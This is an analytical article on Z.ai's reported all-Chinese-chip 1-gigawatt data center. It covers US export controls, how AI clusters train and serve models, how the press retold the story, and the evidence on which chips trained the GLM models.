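# The Chinese AI chips and cluster design of Z.ai's 1-gigawatt data center

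## Z.ai, its access to chips, and how an AI cluster works

In July 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing one unnamed person, that the Chinese AI developer Z.ai had finished a 1-gigawatt data center that uses only Chinese-made chips and had switched on part of it. The first reports did not identify the chip supplier, the site's location or the network that connects the chips.

### Z.ai and its access to chips

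Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, develops large language models under the name GLM. The company started in 2019 and grew out of research at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its current flagship, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its learned numbers (the weights) and run it on their own hardware.

On January 8, 2026, Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology. The share sale raised HK$4.35 billion (US$558 million), according to The Star's *Startups go public in litmus test for Chinese AI* (2026). Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised Z.ai on the sale, called the listing the world's first by a large AI model developer.

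Z.ai's accounts suggest that until then it mostly rented computing from other companies. In Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, the company reported capital expenditure of RMB74.7 million (about US$10 million) for 2025, down from RMB462.3 million the year before. It attributed the rise in its cost of sales mainly to fees for computing services. The servers alone for a site of the reported scale cost billions of dollars, according to ifeng's *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026), which relayed the Bloomberg story. So either Z.ai spent nearly all of that money in 2026, after the listing and a later share sale, or another company owns much of the hardware and Z.ai pays to use it.

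Z.ai needs more computing power as its cloud business grows. That business, for which Z.ai has to obtain the chips, nearly quadrupled in 2025, although about three quarters of the year's RMB724.3 million in revenue came from models that Z.ai installs on customers' own machines. Knowledge Atlas Technology described a shortage of computing power since February 2026 and promised more work on adapting its models to domestic chips.

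Domestic chips are the company's only dependable legal supply. On January 16, 2025, the US Commerce Department added Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology and nine related companies to its Entity List of organizations that the US government considers a threat to its national security or foreign policy interests. It listed them because, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2025), their AI research advances China's military modernization. Anyone supplying them with items covered by US export rules, including Nvidia's accelerators, now needs a license, which the department refuses by default. Zhipu said in a statement reproduced by Geopolitechs (2025) that the decision had no factual basis and would not materially affect its business.

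Washington has since relaxed its policy on chip sales to China, though not for Z.ai. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, 2026, replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. To qualify, an exporter has to certify that the deal involves no party subject to section 744.11 of the export regulations, and that no such party will get remote access to the chips. The department listed Zhipu under that section, so Z.ai cannot buy an H200 under the new policy, and a Chinese cloud company that buys one cannot rent it to Z.ai.

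Chips in third countries are also now harder for Chinese companies to access. Since November 19, 2026, the US has required a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

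Z.ai may still own or use Nvidia hardware, because the listing blocks new supply but does not take away chips that Z.ai or its cloud providers already had in January 2025. The listing does make an all-Chinese site the expected choice for a company in Z.ai's position. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Chinese participants at a Shanghai AI conference in mid-2026 treated such listings as a main grievance, and removal from the list was the goodwill gesture they most often asked of Washington.

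### The parts of a cluster

The basic part of an AI cluster is the accelerator, a chip that does the arithmetic of AI models, mostly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. Its two main components are a logic die, which does the calculating, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. The memory holds the model's weights and sends them to the logic die through thousands of tiny wires. The research group Epoch AI stresses that a chip's real speed depends on both components, because a fast logic die with slow memory is idle much of the time.

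Makers rate the logic die in operations per second, and one petaFLOPS is a million billion operations per second. The rating depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number, which can be 16 (the BF16 format), 8 (FP8) or 4 (FP4). Fewer bits mean less precision, but the numbers take up less memory and the chip can usually process more of them each second. Huawei's Ascend 950, for example, reaches 1 petaFLOPS in FP8 and 2 in FP4, so comparing one chip's FP4 rating with another's FP8 rating can make two equally fast chips appear to differ by a factor of two.

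A server is a box that typically holds eight accelerators, along with ordinary processors that send them work and network cards that connect them to the outside. Two layers of network connect chips beyond the server. One is the scale-up network, which links a limited group of chips so fast that they work almost as one machine. Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 chips within one rack, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips across 16 racks. Epoch AI says such large groups are arguably where Huawei competes best with Nvidia. Each Huawei chip is weaker, so Huawei connects more of them. Manufacturers sell a scale-up group as a unit, often called a supernode.

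The scale-out network is slower per chip but reaches much further, using switches and optical cables to join many groups into a cluster. Reports on Z.ai repeatedly mention a "10,000-chip cluster", which means at least 10,000 accelerators on one such network that can share a single training job. Building one would take 27 CloudMatrix systems or 139 NVL72 racks.

### What training and serving demand

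Training a model means adjusting its weights, step by step, until it predicts its training text well. Suppose four chips train a model with 10 billion weights, and each chip holds a full copy. In each step, every chip processes a quarter of that step's text, which takes one second. It then has a proposed adjustment for each weight, and the full set takes up 20 gigabytes in BF16. All four chips need the average of the four sets before the next step. Otherwise, their copies of the model would no longer match.

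Chips usually compute the average by passing data around a ring. With four chips, each one sends 30 gigabytes to its neighbor. Over links that carry 500 gigabytes per second, this takes 0.06 seconds, so the whole step takes 1.06 seconds. Over links that carry 50 gigabytes per second, it takes 0.6 seconds, so the step takes 1.6 seconds and the chips spend more than a third of their time not calculating. One slow link delays the step as much as four would, because everything in the ring has to cross it. A slow chip also delays the others. If one of the four needs 1.5 seconds for its share of the text, the other three wait half a second at every step.

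A cluster of 10,000 chips works the same way, but it has thousands more parts that can be slow or break. Epoch AI notes that communication overhead grows at the scale of frontier training runs, which use tens of thousands of chips.

Engineers can hide part of the delay by sending the first results while the chip is still calculating the rest. Some models are also too big for one chip. A model with 700 billion weights in FP8 fills 700 gigabytes, about five times the memory of a typical current accelerator, and training needs several times more space for the adjustments and other working data. Engineers then cut the model itself into pieces, and the chips that hold the pieces have to exchange intermediate results many times within each step. Engineers try to keep this heaviest traffic inside a scale-up group, which is the main technical reason the group's size matters, and leave the once-per-step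 averaging to the scale-out network.

Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer users. It requires far less communication between chips than training does. A group of chips just large enough to hold one copy of the model can answer its share of prompts independently, so if one group fails, the others keep working. An operator can add groups one at a time, use different makes of chip for different groups, and put the groups in different buildings. Ten thousand chips can therefore serve a model well even if their scale-out network is too mediocre for them to train one well.

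Z.ai apparently plans to use the reported site both to train its GLM models and to deploy them, according to Chang (2026) in *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*. How demanding the network has to be depends on the split between training and deployment, which nobody has published.

Modern training also includes much work that resembles serving. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model attempts tasks such as fixing software, and training adjusts its weights to favor the attempts that worked. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts. Knowledge Atlas Technology describes an in-house system called Slime that completely separates producing attempts from updating the weights, so neither has to wait for the other. With such a system, only the chips that update the weights need the tight connections of the four-chip example.

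Serving a model has two stages. In the first, prefill, the model processes all the words of the prompt at once. The chip uses each number it fetches from memory in many calculations, so the speed of the logic die sets the limit. In the second, decode, the model writes the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the weights again, along with the KV cache, which stores intermediate results from the conversation so far, so memory bandwidth sets the limit.

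If a chip has to read 40 gigabytes from memory per token, it can generate at most 100 tokens per second for one user with memory that delivers 4 terabytes per second, and at most 40 with memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes per second, however fast its arithmetic. Serving many users in the same pass raises the total output but not the limit for any one reply. Two versions of the Ascend 950 have these bandwidths and use the same compute die. Epoch AI infers that Huawei, which is short of HBM, uses slower, more plentiful memory for the prefill version and saves the HBM for the other. An operator can run prefill and decode on different chips, so a site for serving may well hold more than one kind.

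### Why a gigawatt does not measure computing power

A cluster does less computing than its chips' peak ratings suggest. Utilization, called model FLOPs utilization (MFU) in research papers, is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic capacity that a training run uses. In the four-chip example, slow links alone would limit utilization to about 62 percent, and memory delays and imperfect software lower it further in practice. At 40 percent utilization, 10,000 chips do as much work as 4,000 running at their peak rate.

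The usefulness of Chinese AI chips depends heavily on software. Epoch AI considers Huawei's programming tools far less mature than Nvidia's and expects the gap between the two companies' chips to be wider in practice than in their specifications. Asia Society found that the chip shortage also takes up Chinese developers' engineering time, because they have to adapt their models to domestic chips. Z.ai seems to recognize the importance of software. Chang reported that it had bought XCore Sigma, a spin-off of the Chinese Academy of Sciences whose software helps operators get more out of AI chips from different vendors.

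Analysts often compare different chips using H100-equivalents, which express a chip's rated computing power relative to Nvidia's 2022 H100. Epoch AI bases the figure on total processing performance, a measure from US export rules that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of the number format. The Ascend 950 is rated at 2 petaFLOPS in 4-bit FP4 and the H100 at roughly 2 petaFLOPS in 8-bit FP8, so an Ascend 950 counts as 0.5 H100-equivalents. The figure is useful for adding up fleets of different chips, but it leaves out memory, networks and software, so it tends to overstate the performance of Chinese hardware.

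A gigawatt, by contrast, is a rate of electricity use, about what 750,000 homes draw. To convert a site's electricity use to computing power, one first divides it by the facility overhead, the ratio of the site's total power to the power of its computing equipment. With an overhead of 1.25, a 1-gigawatt site has 800 megawatts for computing equipment, and the rest goes mostly to cooling. Dividing the 800 megawatts by the all-in power per chip, which includes each chip's share of processors and network gear, gives the number of chips. Multiplying that number by the speed of each chip and by utilization gives the computing power.

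All of these factors vary, and the chip varies most. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell, the previous generation. If that holds, two sites that draw the same power and use Nvidia chips one generation apart could differ more than fivefold in computing. Chinese accelerators trail Blackwell on performance per watt, as Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* points out, so a gigawatt of them does less training work than a gigawatt of Nvidia systems. How much less depends on which chips Z.ai uses and how much of the gigawatt it has filled.

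## What the reports say about the site

Almost all published accounts of the site derive from one Bloomberg story, which relies on a single unnamed source. Bloomberg published it on Monday, July 20, 2026, according to ServerNews' *Z.AI построила гигантский ИИ ЦОД исключительно на китайских ускорителях* (2026), a Russian retelling that links to the original. ifeng had a close Chinese version online by 6:52 the next morning, Beijing time, and Tom's Hardware gave one of the fuller English accounts. The retellings differ slightly, and some of the differences change what Z.ai appears to have built.

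### Bloomberg's claims

Bloomberg's source said that the site is finished, partly operating and equipped only with Chinese chips. The source also said that it will help Z.ai develop its GLM models, but did not disclose its cost or how long construction took. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre*.

The site could draw a gigawatt, but none of the reports gives a figure for what it draws now. The comparison with 750,000 homes assumes the site is running at full load, according to *Z.AI建成1吉瓦数据中心仅用国产芯片 股价涨37%* (2026), a short item on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. A gigawatt is large but not extraordinary for China's data center industry. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which maps more than 1,000 facilities for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the national total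 at over 24 gigawatts. Z.ai's site would add about 4 percent to that. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, alone occupies roughly a fifth of China's capacity, or about 5 gigawatts.

According to ifeng's account of Bloomberg's report, the site is among the largest that any Chinese AI company has built, while cloud and telecom companies such as Alibaba and China Telecom remain the biggest builders of computing infrastructure.

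The claim that the site uses only Chinese chips may partly describe plans. ifeng and Tom's Hardware describe it as already true, while ServerNews wrote that the design calls for only Chinese chips, and 中财网 that Z.ai plans to use only Chinese AI chips. All four reports could be right if the chips now in place are Chinese and Z.ai intends to add no others. The claim seems to be about accelerators. None of the reports mentions who made the site's CPUs, memory or network switches.

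### Several clusters, not necessarily at this site

Bloomberg's source also said that Z.ai "has now built or operates" several computing clusters with more than 10,000 chips each, a wording that Tom's Hardware and ifeng both preserve. The "or" means that Z.ai may only operate some of these clusters, using someone else's building and hardware. The sentence doesn't place the clusters at the new site, and ifeng's version doesn't specify that their chips are Chinese.

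Most retellings ignored at least one of these gaps. The Next Web wrote that Z.ai "now runs" several such clusters and that none of the chips are Nvidia's. TechNode, which covers Chinese technology, shortened the claim to "operates", but kept the clusters separate from the site by saying that Z.ai "also" operates them. 中财网 shortened it to "built" and said the clusters use domestic chips. Noqta, in a secondary page from July 22, placed the clusters inside the data center.

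A figure from later on July 21 puts the number of chips at the site at 10,000 or more, which makes that last version unlikely. Several clusters of more than 10,000 chips would total over 20,000, and "at least 10,000" would be an odd way to describe that. It seems more likely that the site held roughly one such cluster in July and that the others are elsewhere. That would also fit Z.ai's accounts, which show that the company mostly rented its computing until the end of 2025. This reading is not certain, because "at least" sets no upper limit.

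The difference matters for training, because clusters in different cities can serve users side by side but cannot easily share a training job.

### Installed chips and planned chips

Bloomberg's first version, as reported by ifeng, gave no number of chips for the site. The earliest account with a number is 中财网's, published at 23:10 on July 21, which says at least 10,000 Chinese chips were already installed. 中财网 credited no source, but its item gives the same facts as ifeng's in much the same order and adds the day's closing share price, so it probably follows an updated Bloomberg story.

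All About Industries, a trade publication, published a fuller version some time after August 26. It credits Bloomberg and Bloomberg's insider, repeats the figure of at least 10,000 chips, and adds that Z.ai would need hundreds of thousands to equip the site fully.

Ten thousand chips are only 2 to 5 percent of the 200,000 to 500,000 needed to fill the site. The true number in July may have been higher, but even 50,000 would have been only a quarter of the lower figure. "Finished" therefore most likely describes the buildings, power supply and cooling, not the computing equipment. Tom's Hardware, which did not have the chip count, had already warned that China can put up the buildings for a 1-gigawatt data center much faster than it can make enough chips to use that much power.

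It is unclear whether the insider gave the figure of "hundreds of thousands" of chips or Bloomberg calculated it. If the insider gave it, it may reflect a purchasing plan at Z.ai. If Bloomberg divided a gigawatt by the power a typical chip uses, it is only an estimate of how many chips the site could power. None of the accounts mentions an order for the remaining chips or says when Z.ai expects to have them.

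In late August Z.ai disclosed that it had served a new model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on more than 100,000 Chinese chips. Z.ai did not name the makers of those chips, and nothing ties the chips to the new data center. An All About Industries article reported the 100,000 figure but still gave at least 10,000 chips for the site.

### The Chinese reports of July 21

Several Chinese newspapers and news sites carried the story on the morning after Bloomberg published it, but some of their wording overlaps, so they may not be separate confirmation. At 9:17, 证券时报's *智谱1GW算力、顶尖Infra相继落子 下一代布局渐明* appeared on the website of the Securities Times, a financial daily. At 9:30, 钛媒体's *智谱AI落地1GW国产算力中心，同步完成对中科加禾的收购* reproduced a text from the STAR Market Daily, another financial outlet. 罗 (2026), a Beijing News reporter, used nearly the same words in *智谱收购中科加禾，并落地1GW级国产AI算力数据中心* and wrote only that the newspaper had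 "learned" of the site on July 21. The same opening sentence appeared at 10:38 in 华尔街见闻's *智谱股价一度涨19%，落地1GW级算力数据中心建设，全部采用国产AI芯片*, credited to the business news outlet Yicai.

The attributions are the best evidence that these outlets shared a text. All three of the longer versions contain a sentence saying that Z.ai has filled two key gaps, one in the supply of computing power and one in getting the most out of it. 证券时报 attributes the sentence to "analysts", the STAR Market Daily text attributes it to a person familiar with the matter, and 罗 printed it without attribution. Three newsrooms that had each done their own interviews would not have produced the same sentence with different attributions.

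The origin of the shared text is less clear. Half of it concerns Z.ai's purchase of the software company XCore Sigma, which ifeng's rendering of the Bloomberg story does not mention, so the text is not simply a translation of Bloomberg. Two of the versions also praise Z.ai's prospects, saying that its next model will be larger and more intelligent and that the company is building a complete competitive system, which reads like publicity material. If Z.ai or its advisers supplied the text, the company has in effect confirmed the site anonymously. Alternatively, one newsroom may have taken the news of the site from Bloomberg and added the acquisition, and the others may have copied the result. 证券时报 credits the news of the site to "media reports", which supports this second explanation.

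The Chinese reports add at most one source to Bloomberg's, and possibly none. They also add no physical details, such as the supplier, the location or the number of chips.

The *South China Morning Post* is more likely to have done its own reporting. Chang, who wrote the newspaper's story that evening, cited more than one source ("people familiar with the matter") and attributed the XCore Sigma purchase to "the interviewees", which suggests that the newspaper spoke to someone itself. Chang did not credit Bloomberg, and asked Z.ai for comment but got no immediate reply. However, the line under the headline refers to "reports" that Z.ai had completed the site, and one of Chang's sources could be the person who spoke to Bloomberg. The article may well rest on a second source, but readers cannot confirm this from the text.

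Z.ai's shares, which had lost more than 40 percent in a week, closed 37 percent higher on the news on July 21, at HK$1,219 (US$155), according to Chang. The Standard's *Zhipu AIs stocks surge 40pc on its Chinese chip powered data center* reported that they were up by more than 40 percent at one point in the day. A person close to the company could therefore have had a reason to describe a partly filled site as finished, which is one more reason to read "finished" narrowly. The rise in the share price is not evidence that anyone invented or exaggerated the story.

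### How an unnamed supplier became Huawei

The Next Web said that Bloomberg had not named the chips, then listed Huawei, Cambricon and Alibaba as the Chinese companies competing to close the gap with Nvidia. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, listed the same three. Both articles mention the companies to describe the market, and neither identifies them as suppliers to the site.

Tom's Hardware said that the source did not name the supplier, then argued that Z.ai's recent training history "points to Huawei". The article presents this as an inference, and it is a reasonable one.

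By July 22, Noqta was reporting the inference as fact. It described a facility "built entirely on Huawei's Ascend accelerators" that runs MindSpore, Huawei's software framework for building and training AI models. It attributed the story only to Bloomberg, which had not named a supplier. It also said sources close to the company had "confirmed" the site's scale, although Bloomberg had cited only one person and had no confirmation from Z.ai.

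Huawei may still be the supplier, or the largest of several. Bloomberg's claims allow for more than one, and the purchase of XCore Sigma would suit a mix of vendors. The detail about MindSpore is less reliable than the one about Ascend. Anyone could guess Huawei from its position in the Chinese market, but knowing which framework the site runs requires information about the site, and Noqta shows no sign of having any.

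### Where the site is and who built it

None of the accounts gives the site's location, or even its province. Everlyn and colleagues describe China's data center industry moving inland under a national program called "Eastern Data, Western Compute" and pressure from AI demand. An inland site is therefore a fair guess, but it is based only on this general trend, not on evidence about Z.ai's data center.

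It is also unclear who is building the site. Headlines name Z.ai, and The Next Web wrote that the company is betting on owning the hardware, but none of the claims attributed to Bloomberg's source is about ownership. Even the biggest users in China tend to rent. Everlyn and colleagues found that ByteDance rents nearly all of its capacity and that state-owned telecom carriers still own a third of the national total.

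The construction schedule also suggests that another company was involved. Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt facility in under 12 months, according to the same survey. They can put up several such buildings at once, so a gigawatt need not take ten times as long. But a site of this size that was ready in July 2026 probably broke ground before Z.ai's stock market listing in January, and Z.ai's capital spending in 2025 was far too small to have paid for the start of construction. A landlord or a carrier may have put up the buildings and leased them to Z.ai.

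If so, the land records, building permits and power contracts would be in that other company's name, and a search for Z.ai would miss them. The lack of public records is therefore only weak evidence against the story. The sector is also poorly documented. Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates of China's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15, and several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares. The SemiAnalysis database behind their survey identifies the tenants of each building, so it is one of the few sources an outsider might use to match Z.ai to an address.

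A later All About Industries article adds little to the July account. It repeats the 1-gigawatt figure, the partial operation and the minimum of 10,000 chips, and names neither a supplier nor a location.

### What an anonymous source can establish

Bloomberg's story is good evidence that the project exists. A person with access could easily know that the buildings are up, that some of the machines are running and that the chips are Chinese. The claims also fit Z.ai's shortage of computing power and the US export rules. Repetition by other outlets doesn't strengthen the evidence, since nearly all of them rely on the same person.

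Outsiders could test some of the claims with satellite images if they knew where the site was. A gigawatt site needs large electrical substations and a lot of cooling equipment, and both are visible in such images. Knowing the location would therefore help more than another anonymous source in checking whether the site is as big as Bloomberg's source said. Images taken some months apart could also show whether construction ended in July.

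The chips, however, cannot be identified from above, because a hall full of Huawei servers looks the same as one full of Cambricon servers, or an empty one. Evidence about them has to come from Z.ai, a supplier, a contractor or another insider. Even a truthful insider may know only part of the design. Someone who has walked through the halls can count the racks and read the maker's name on them, but would not learn from this how fast the network between the racks is, or how much of the chips' rated speed a training run achieves. The Next Web similarly wrote that building a cluster does not prove that it can train a leading model as efficiently as an Nvidia one.

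## Which Chinese chips Z.ai is known to have used

Tom's Hardware inferred that Huawei supplied the site because Z.ai had "purportedly" trained GLM-5.2 only on Huawei's Ascend accelerators. There is little evidence for that claim. The evidence that Z.ai used Huawei chips is stronger for a smaller model, the image generator GLM-Image. Z.ai has named seven Chinese vendors whose chips can run its large language models, but its technical documents do not identify the chips used to train them.

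### GLM-Image

In August 2025, Z.ai announced that its GLM models ran on Huawei's Ascend chips for servers and Kirin chips for phones and laptops, according to Tech Wire Asia (2025). Z.ai also planned to fine-tune the models on Huawei's cloud using CANN, the software that lets programs control Ascend chips (Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA). Fine-tuning briefly trains a finished model further, which takes far less computing than training one from scratch.

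Z.ai went further with GLM-Image. On January 14, 2026, it announced that it had trained the model on Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 servers with Huawei's MindSpore framework. These servers combine Huawei's Ascend accelerators and Kunpeng processors, according to Invezz's *China's Zhipu trains AI image model on Huawei Ascend chips amid sanctions*. TMTPost's *Zhupu, Huawei Open China's First SOTA Multimodal Model Trained on Domestic Chip* (2026) reports that Z.ai used Huawei's hardware and software for every stage from data preparation to training.

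Both companies had a reason to publicize the result, but the claim is specific, and Z.ai made it under its own name. It is good evidence that Z.ai's engineers can complete a training job on Ascend chips, though much weaker evidence that they can do so on 10,000 of them, because an image model of this kind is much smaller than Z.ai's flagship and does not need a cluster that large.

### Seven vendors for GLM-5

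Z.ai released GLM-5, a language model with 744 billion weights, on February 11, 2026. According to the technical report *GLM-5* (Zeng, Lv, Hou et al., 2026), Z.ai adapted the model to chips from Huawei, Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Enflame. Caixin Global (2026) described the work with Huawei, Moore Threads and Cambricon as "deep inference adaptation", so that work concerned serving the model, not training it.

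Z.ai may support some of the seven makes on the list only for its customers, without running them in its own data centers. It earns most of its revenue from models installed on customers' own machines, and many of those customers are public bodies or state-owned companies. Telecom companies provided 13.6 percent of this on-premise revenue in the first nine months of 2025 and other public-sector clients another 29.4 percent, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, which draws on Z.ai's prospectus. Such customers have probably bought various Chinese chips, and Z.ai can sell to more of them if GLM-5 runs on the chips they own.

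The list helps narrow down the possible suppliers. It does not include Alibaba, which some of the July press reports mentioned as a rival to Nvidia, or Biren and Iluvatar Corex, two smaller makers that joined a Chinese alliance of chip and model companies in 2025. Z.ai may have adapted its models to their chips since, but a company filling a data center in the first half of 2026 would probably have bought chips that already ran its flagship model.

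### What the adaptation involved

Zeng and colleagues describe the work in detail only for Huawei, using its Atlas servers as their case study. Z.ai wanted to fit all of GLM-5 in the memory of one Atlas 800T A3, the successor to the server used to train GLM-Image. This was the first problem, because the model's weights take up about 1.5 terabytes in BF16.

Z.ai solved this by storing the weights in fewer bits. GLM-5 is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its weights belong to blocks called experts, and it uses only a few of these blocks for each token. About 40 billion of its 744 billion weights are active at a time. Z.ai stored the experts' weights as 4-bit integers (INT4) and most of the rest as 8-bit integers (INT8), which reduces their total size to around 400 gigabytes. The calculations use 8-bit numbers.

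Integer arithmetic takes few computing resources, but integers handle extreme values badly. An 8-bit integer can represent 255 evenly spaced values from −127 to 127. If a set of numbers lies between −1 and 1, the steps between representable values are about 0.008, which is small enough. If one number in the set is 100, the steps have to be about 0.8 to cover it, and everything between −0.39 and 0.39 rounds to zero. Z.ai therefore used QuaRot, which mathematically rotates the numbers to spread an extreme value across many ordinary ones, and a second method that chooses the step sizes.

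Z.ai also prepared the model for 4-bit storage by training it with weights rounded to INT4 in one of the later stages, so that the model learned to tolerate the loss of precision. This stage could have run on non-Huawei chips, since any accelerator can simulate the rounding.

The second problem was speed. A model runs as a series of small routines, called kernels, and each one normally reads its input from memory and writes its result back. Z.ai rewrote the most important kernels for Ascend. One new kernel merges 13 steps that prepare data for the attention mechanism, the part of the model that draws on earlier text. Intermediate results can then stay on the chip instead of going to memory after each step. An Ascend chip has separate units for multiplying large tables of numbers and for simpler arithmetic, and the merged kernel uses both at once.

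Two more kernels handle GLM-5's sparse attention. For each new token, the model scores all the earlier ones and attends only to the 2,048 most relevant. One kernel does the scoring and selection in a single pass. The other fetches the selected entries and computes attention over them in parallel.

Z.ai then modified vLLM-Ascend and SGLang, two open-source inference engines, which are programs that receive prompts and schedule the work. One change lets the chip prepare the next token while the server copies out the previous one. Another splits up the exchange of results between chips so that it overlaps with calculation. The engines also generate several tokens per pass. This helps most during decode, because the chip reads the weights once for several tokens instead of once for each.

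According to Zeng and colleagues, a single Chinese server running GLM-5 now performs about as well as "dual-GPU international clusters" and halves the cost of serving long texts. They don't name the foreign GPU or give the speeds they compared, so the claim is hard to use.

All of this concerns serving. Training also needs kernels that compute how to adjust each weight, and fast communication among far more chips. A vendor's place on the list of seven is therefore no evidence that its chips could train GLM-5.

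One design decision suggests that Z.ai had chips other than Nvidia's leading models in mind before training began. GLM-5 uses a form of attention from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which chose the number of attention heads (units that each process the earlier text separately) to suit Nvidia's H800. Zeng and colleagues considered that number inappropriate for other hardware. They cut the number of heads by a third and made each one larger, which reduced the computation needed for decode without changing the amount needed for training. "Other hardware" may mean Ascend, though it could also include Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market that does arithmetic much more slowly than the H800.

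### The dispute over GLM-5's training

Within two weeks of the release, websites reported that Z.ai had trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips. Intelligibberish's *GLM-5* (2026) described "a cluster of 100,000 Huawei Ascend 910B chips" running MindSpore. An article on the website AI Productivity, *China's GLM-5 Matches Frontier Models on Key Benchmarks Using Zero Nvidia Chips*, gave the same number. Zeng and colleagues do not name any chips or give a cluster size in their account of the training.

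Reuters may have contributed to the confusion. Citing a company statement, it reported on the day of the release that Z.ai had developed GLM-5 "using domestically manufactured chips for inference", including chips from Huawei, Moore Threads, Cambricon and Kunlunxin. The word "developed" suggests training, but "inference" refers to running the trained model. The phrase could also mean that Z.ai trained GLM-5 on inference chips, but this is unlikely because the technical report discusses the same vendors only in connection with deployment.

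A Hugging Face post titled *GLM-5* soon dropped the qualification, crediting Reuters with the claim that Z.ai had trained the model entirely on Ascend chips with MindSpore. Reuters mentioned neither MindSpore nor training in its sentence about chips. The post did add that Z.ai had not confirmed the claim.

The GLM-5 technical report shows that at least the reinforcement learning stage of training ran on PyTorch, not Huawei's MindSpore framework. That stage used torch.topk, a routine from PyTorch, which is the framework most AI developers outside Huawei use. This does not rule out Ascend chips, because Huawei provides an adapter that lets PyTorch run on them.

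Zeng and colleagues report a detail that is harder to reconcile with a model trained only on Huawei chips. Training deteriorated sharply within a few steps when they used faster versions of the same routine, including one written in CUDA, which runs directly only on Nvidia's GPUs. Some Chinese vendors offer tools for converting CUDA code to run on their own chips, but the simplest explanation is that Z.ai ran these trials on Nvidia hardware.

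Z.ai also used FP8 to generate the model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. Ascend chips older than the 950 series have no hardware for FP8, which is probably why the Ascend version of GLM-5 uses integers. So the chips that generated those attempts were probably not the 910B chips in the popular story. Zeng and colleagues also mention "GPU utilization" during training, but this is less informative because they use "GPU" for Chinese chips in general, including Huawei's.

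The timing also suggests that Z.ai did not do most of GLM-5's training on Ascend chips. In January 2026 the *South China Morning Post* reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Ascend chips had proved effective for smaller models such as GLM-Image, but that their suitability for training flagship models such as GLM-5 was still undecided. GLM-5 came out less than a month later, after training on 28.5 trillion tokens of text and several rounds of reinforcement learning. Most of that work must have been finished or well under way by mid-January. If Z.ai had done it on Ascend chips, the chips' suitability is unlikely to have still been undecided.

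The figure of 100,000 chips is doubtful for other reasons too. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active weight per token, so 40 billion active weights and 28.5 trillion tokens require about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. If a 910B peaks at 0.3 petaFLOPS in BF16 and training uses 30 percent of that peak, 100,000 chips would finish in about nine days and 10,000 chips in about three months. A 100,000-chip cluster is possible, but training did not require one. Z.ai also could not have bought that many chips, since its capital expenditure for all of 2025 would come to about US$100 per chip. In July 2026, when describing Z.ai's largest computing projects, Bloomberg's source mentioned clusters with more than 10,000 chips, not 100,000.

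Z.ai's silence about which chips it used also suggests that it trained the language model on Nvidia chips rather than Huawei ones. Only four weeks earlier, it had publicized its use of Huawei chips for GLM-Image. Training a leading language model on them would have been a far greater achievement, and Z.ai would have had good reason to announce it. A company on the US Entity List has little reason to advertise that it trained a model on Nvidia chips, even if its cloud providers had acquired them legally.

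GLM-5 was therefore most likely trained mainly on Nvidia hardware, and Z.ai then adapted it to run on Chinese chips. Z.ai has not published a full list of the hardware, so some stages may have used Ascend chips.

### GLM-5.2

The claim that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, without Nvidia hardware is more serious, because at least one outlet attributed it to the company. Hong (2026), a reporter for the South Korean outlet DigitalToday, wrote that Z.ai said it had trained the model using only Ascend accelerators. Hong's article quoted no one from Z.ai and drew on a June 18 story in Decrypt, an outlet that covers cryptocurrency.

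Z.ai's own materials do not support the claim that the model was trained on Chinese chips. Such training was not among the headline features of its announcement, which SemiAnalysis lists as a million-token context, adjustable reasoning effort, changes to the model's design and an unrestricted license. Z.ai's GitHub page for the model, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, explains how to download, run and fine-tune it but does not name the training hardware. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's training methods as undisclosed.

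The Beijing government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) also doesn't mention Huawei or domestic chips, though it praises the model's efficiency and credits "joint hardware-software optimization". Z.ai is based in Beijing, and a local government promoting a local company would normally want to mention domestic chips if the company had used them for the model.

None of this proves the claim false. Z.ai may have made the statement to a journalist or on social media, and it had four months after GLM-5 to move more of its work to Ascend chips. But "trained entirely" may not include the original training. GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 all have 744 billion weights, 40 billion of them active, so the later models may well have started from GLM-5's weights. In that case, Z.ai could have done all the additional training on Huawei chips after doing the original and most expensive part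 on Nvidia's. The same uncertainty applies to GLM-5.3 (August 2026), which uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to SemiAnalysis.

The case for Huawei at the new site therefore should not rest on GLM-5.2, as it does at Tom's Hardware.

### Suppliers and money in Z.ai's filings

Z.ai's prospectus lists its computing suppliers but does not identify the chips. According to ChinaTalk, some of Z.ai's largest purchases in 2022 and 2023 were computing hardware, so it probably owned some machines before the US added it to the Entity List. By 2025, its five largest suppliers were all cloud providers. Every cloud company listed was Chinese, and the list changed from year to year.

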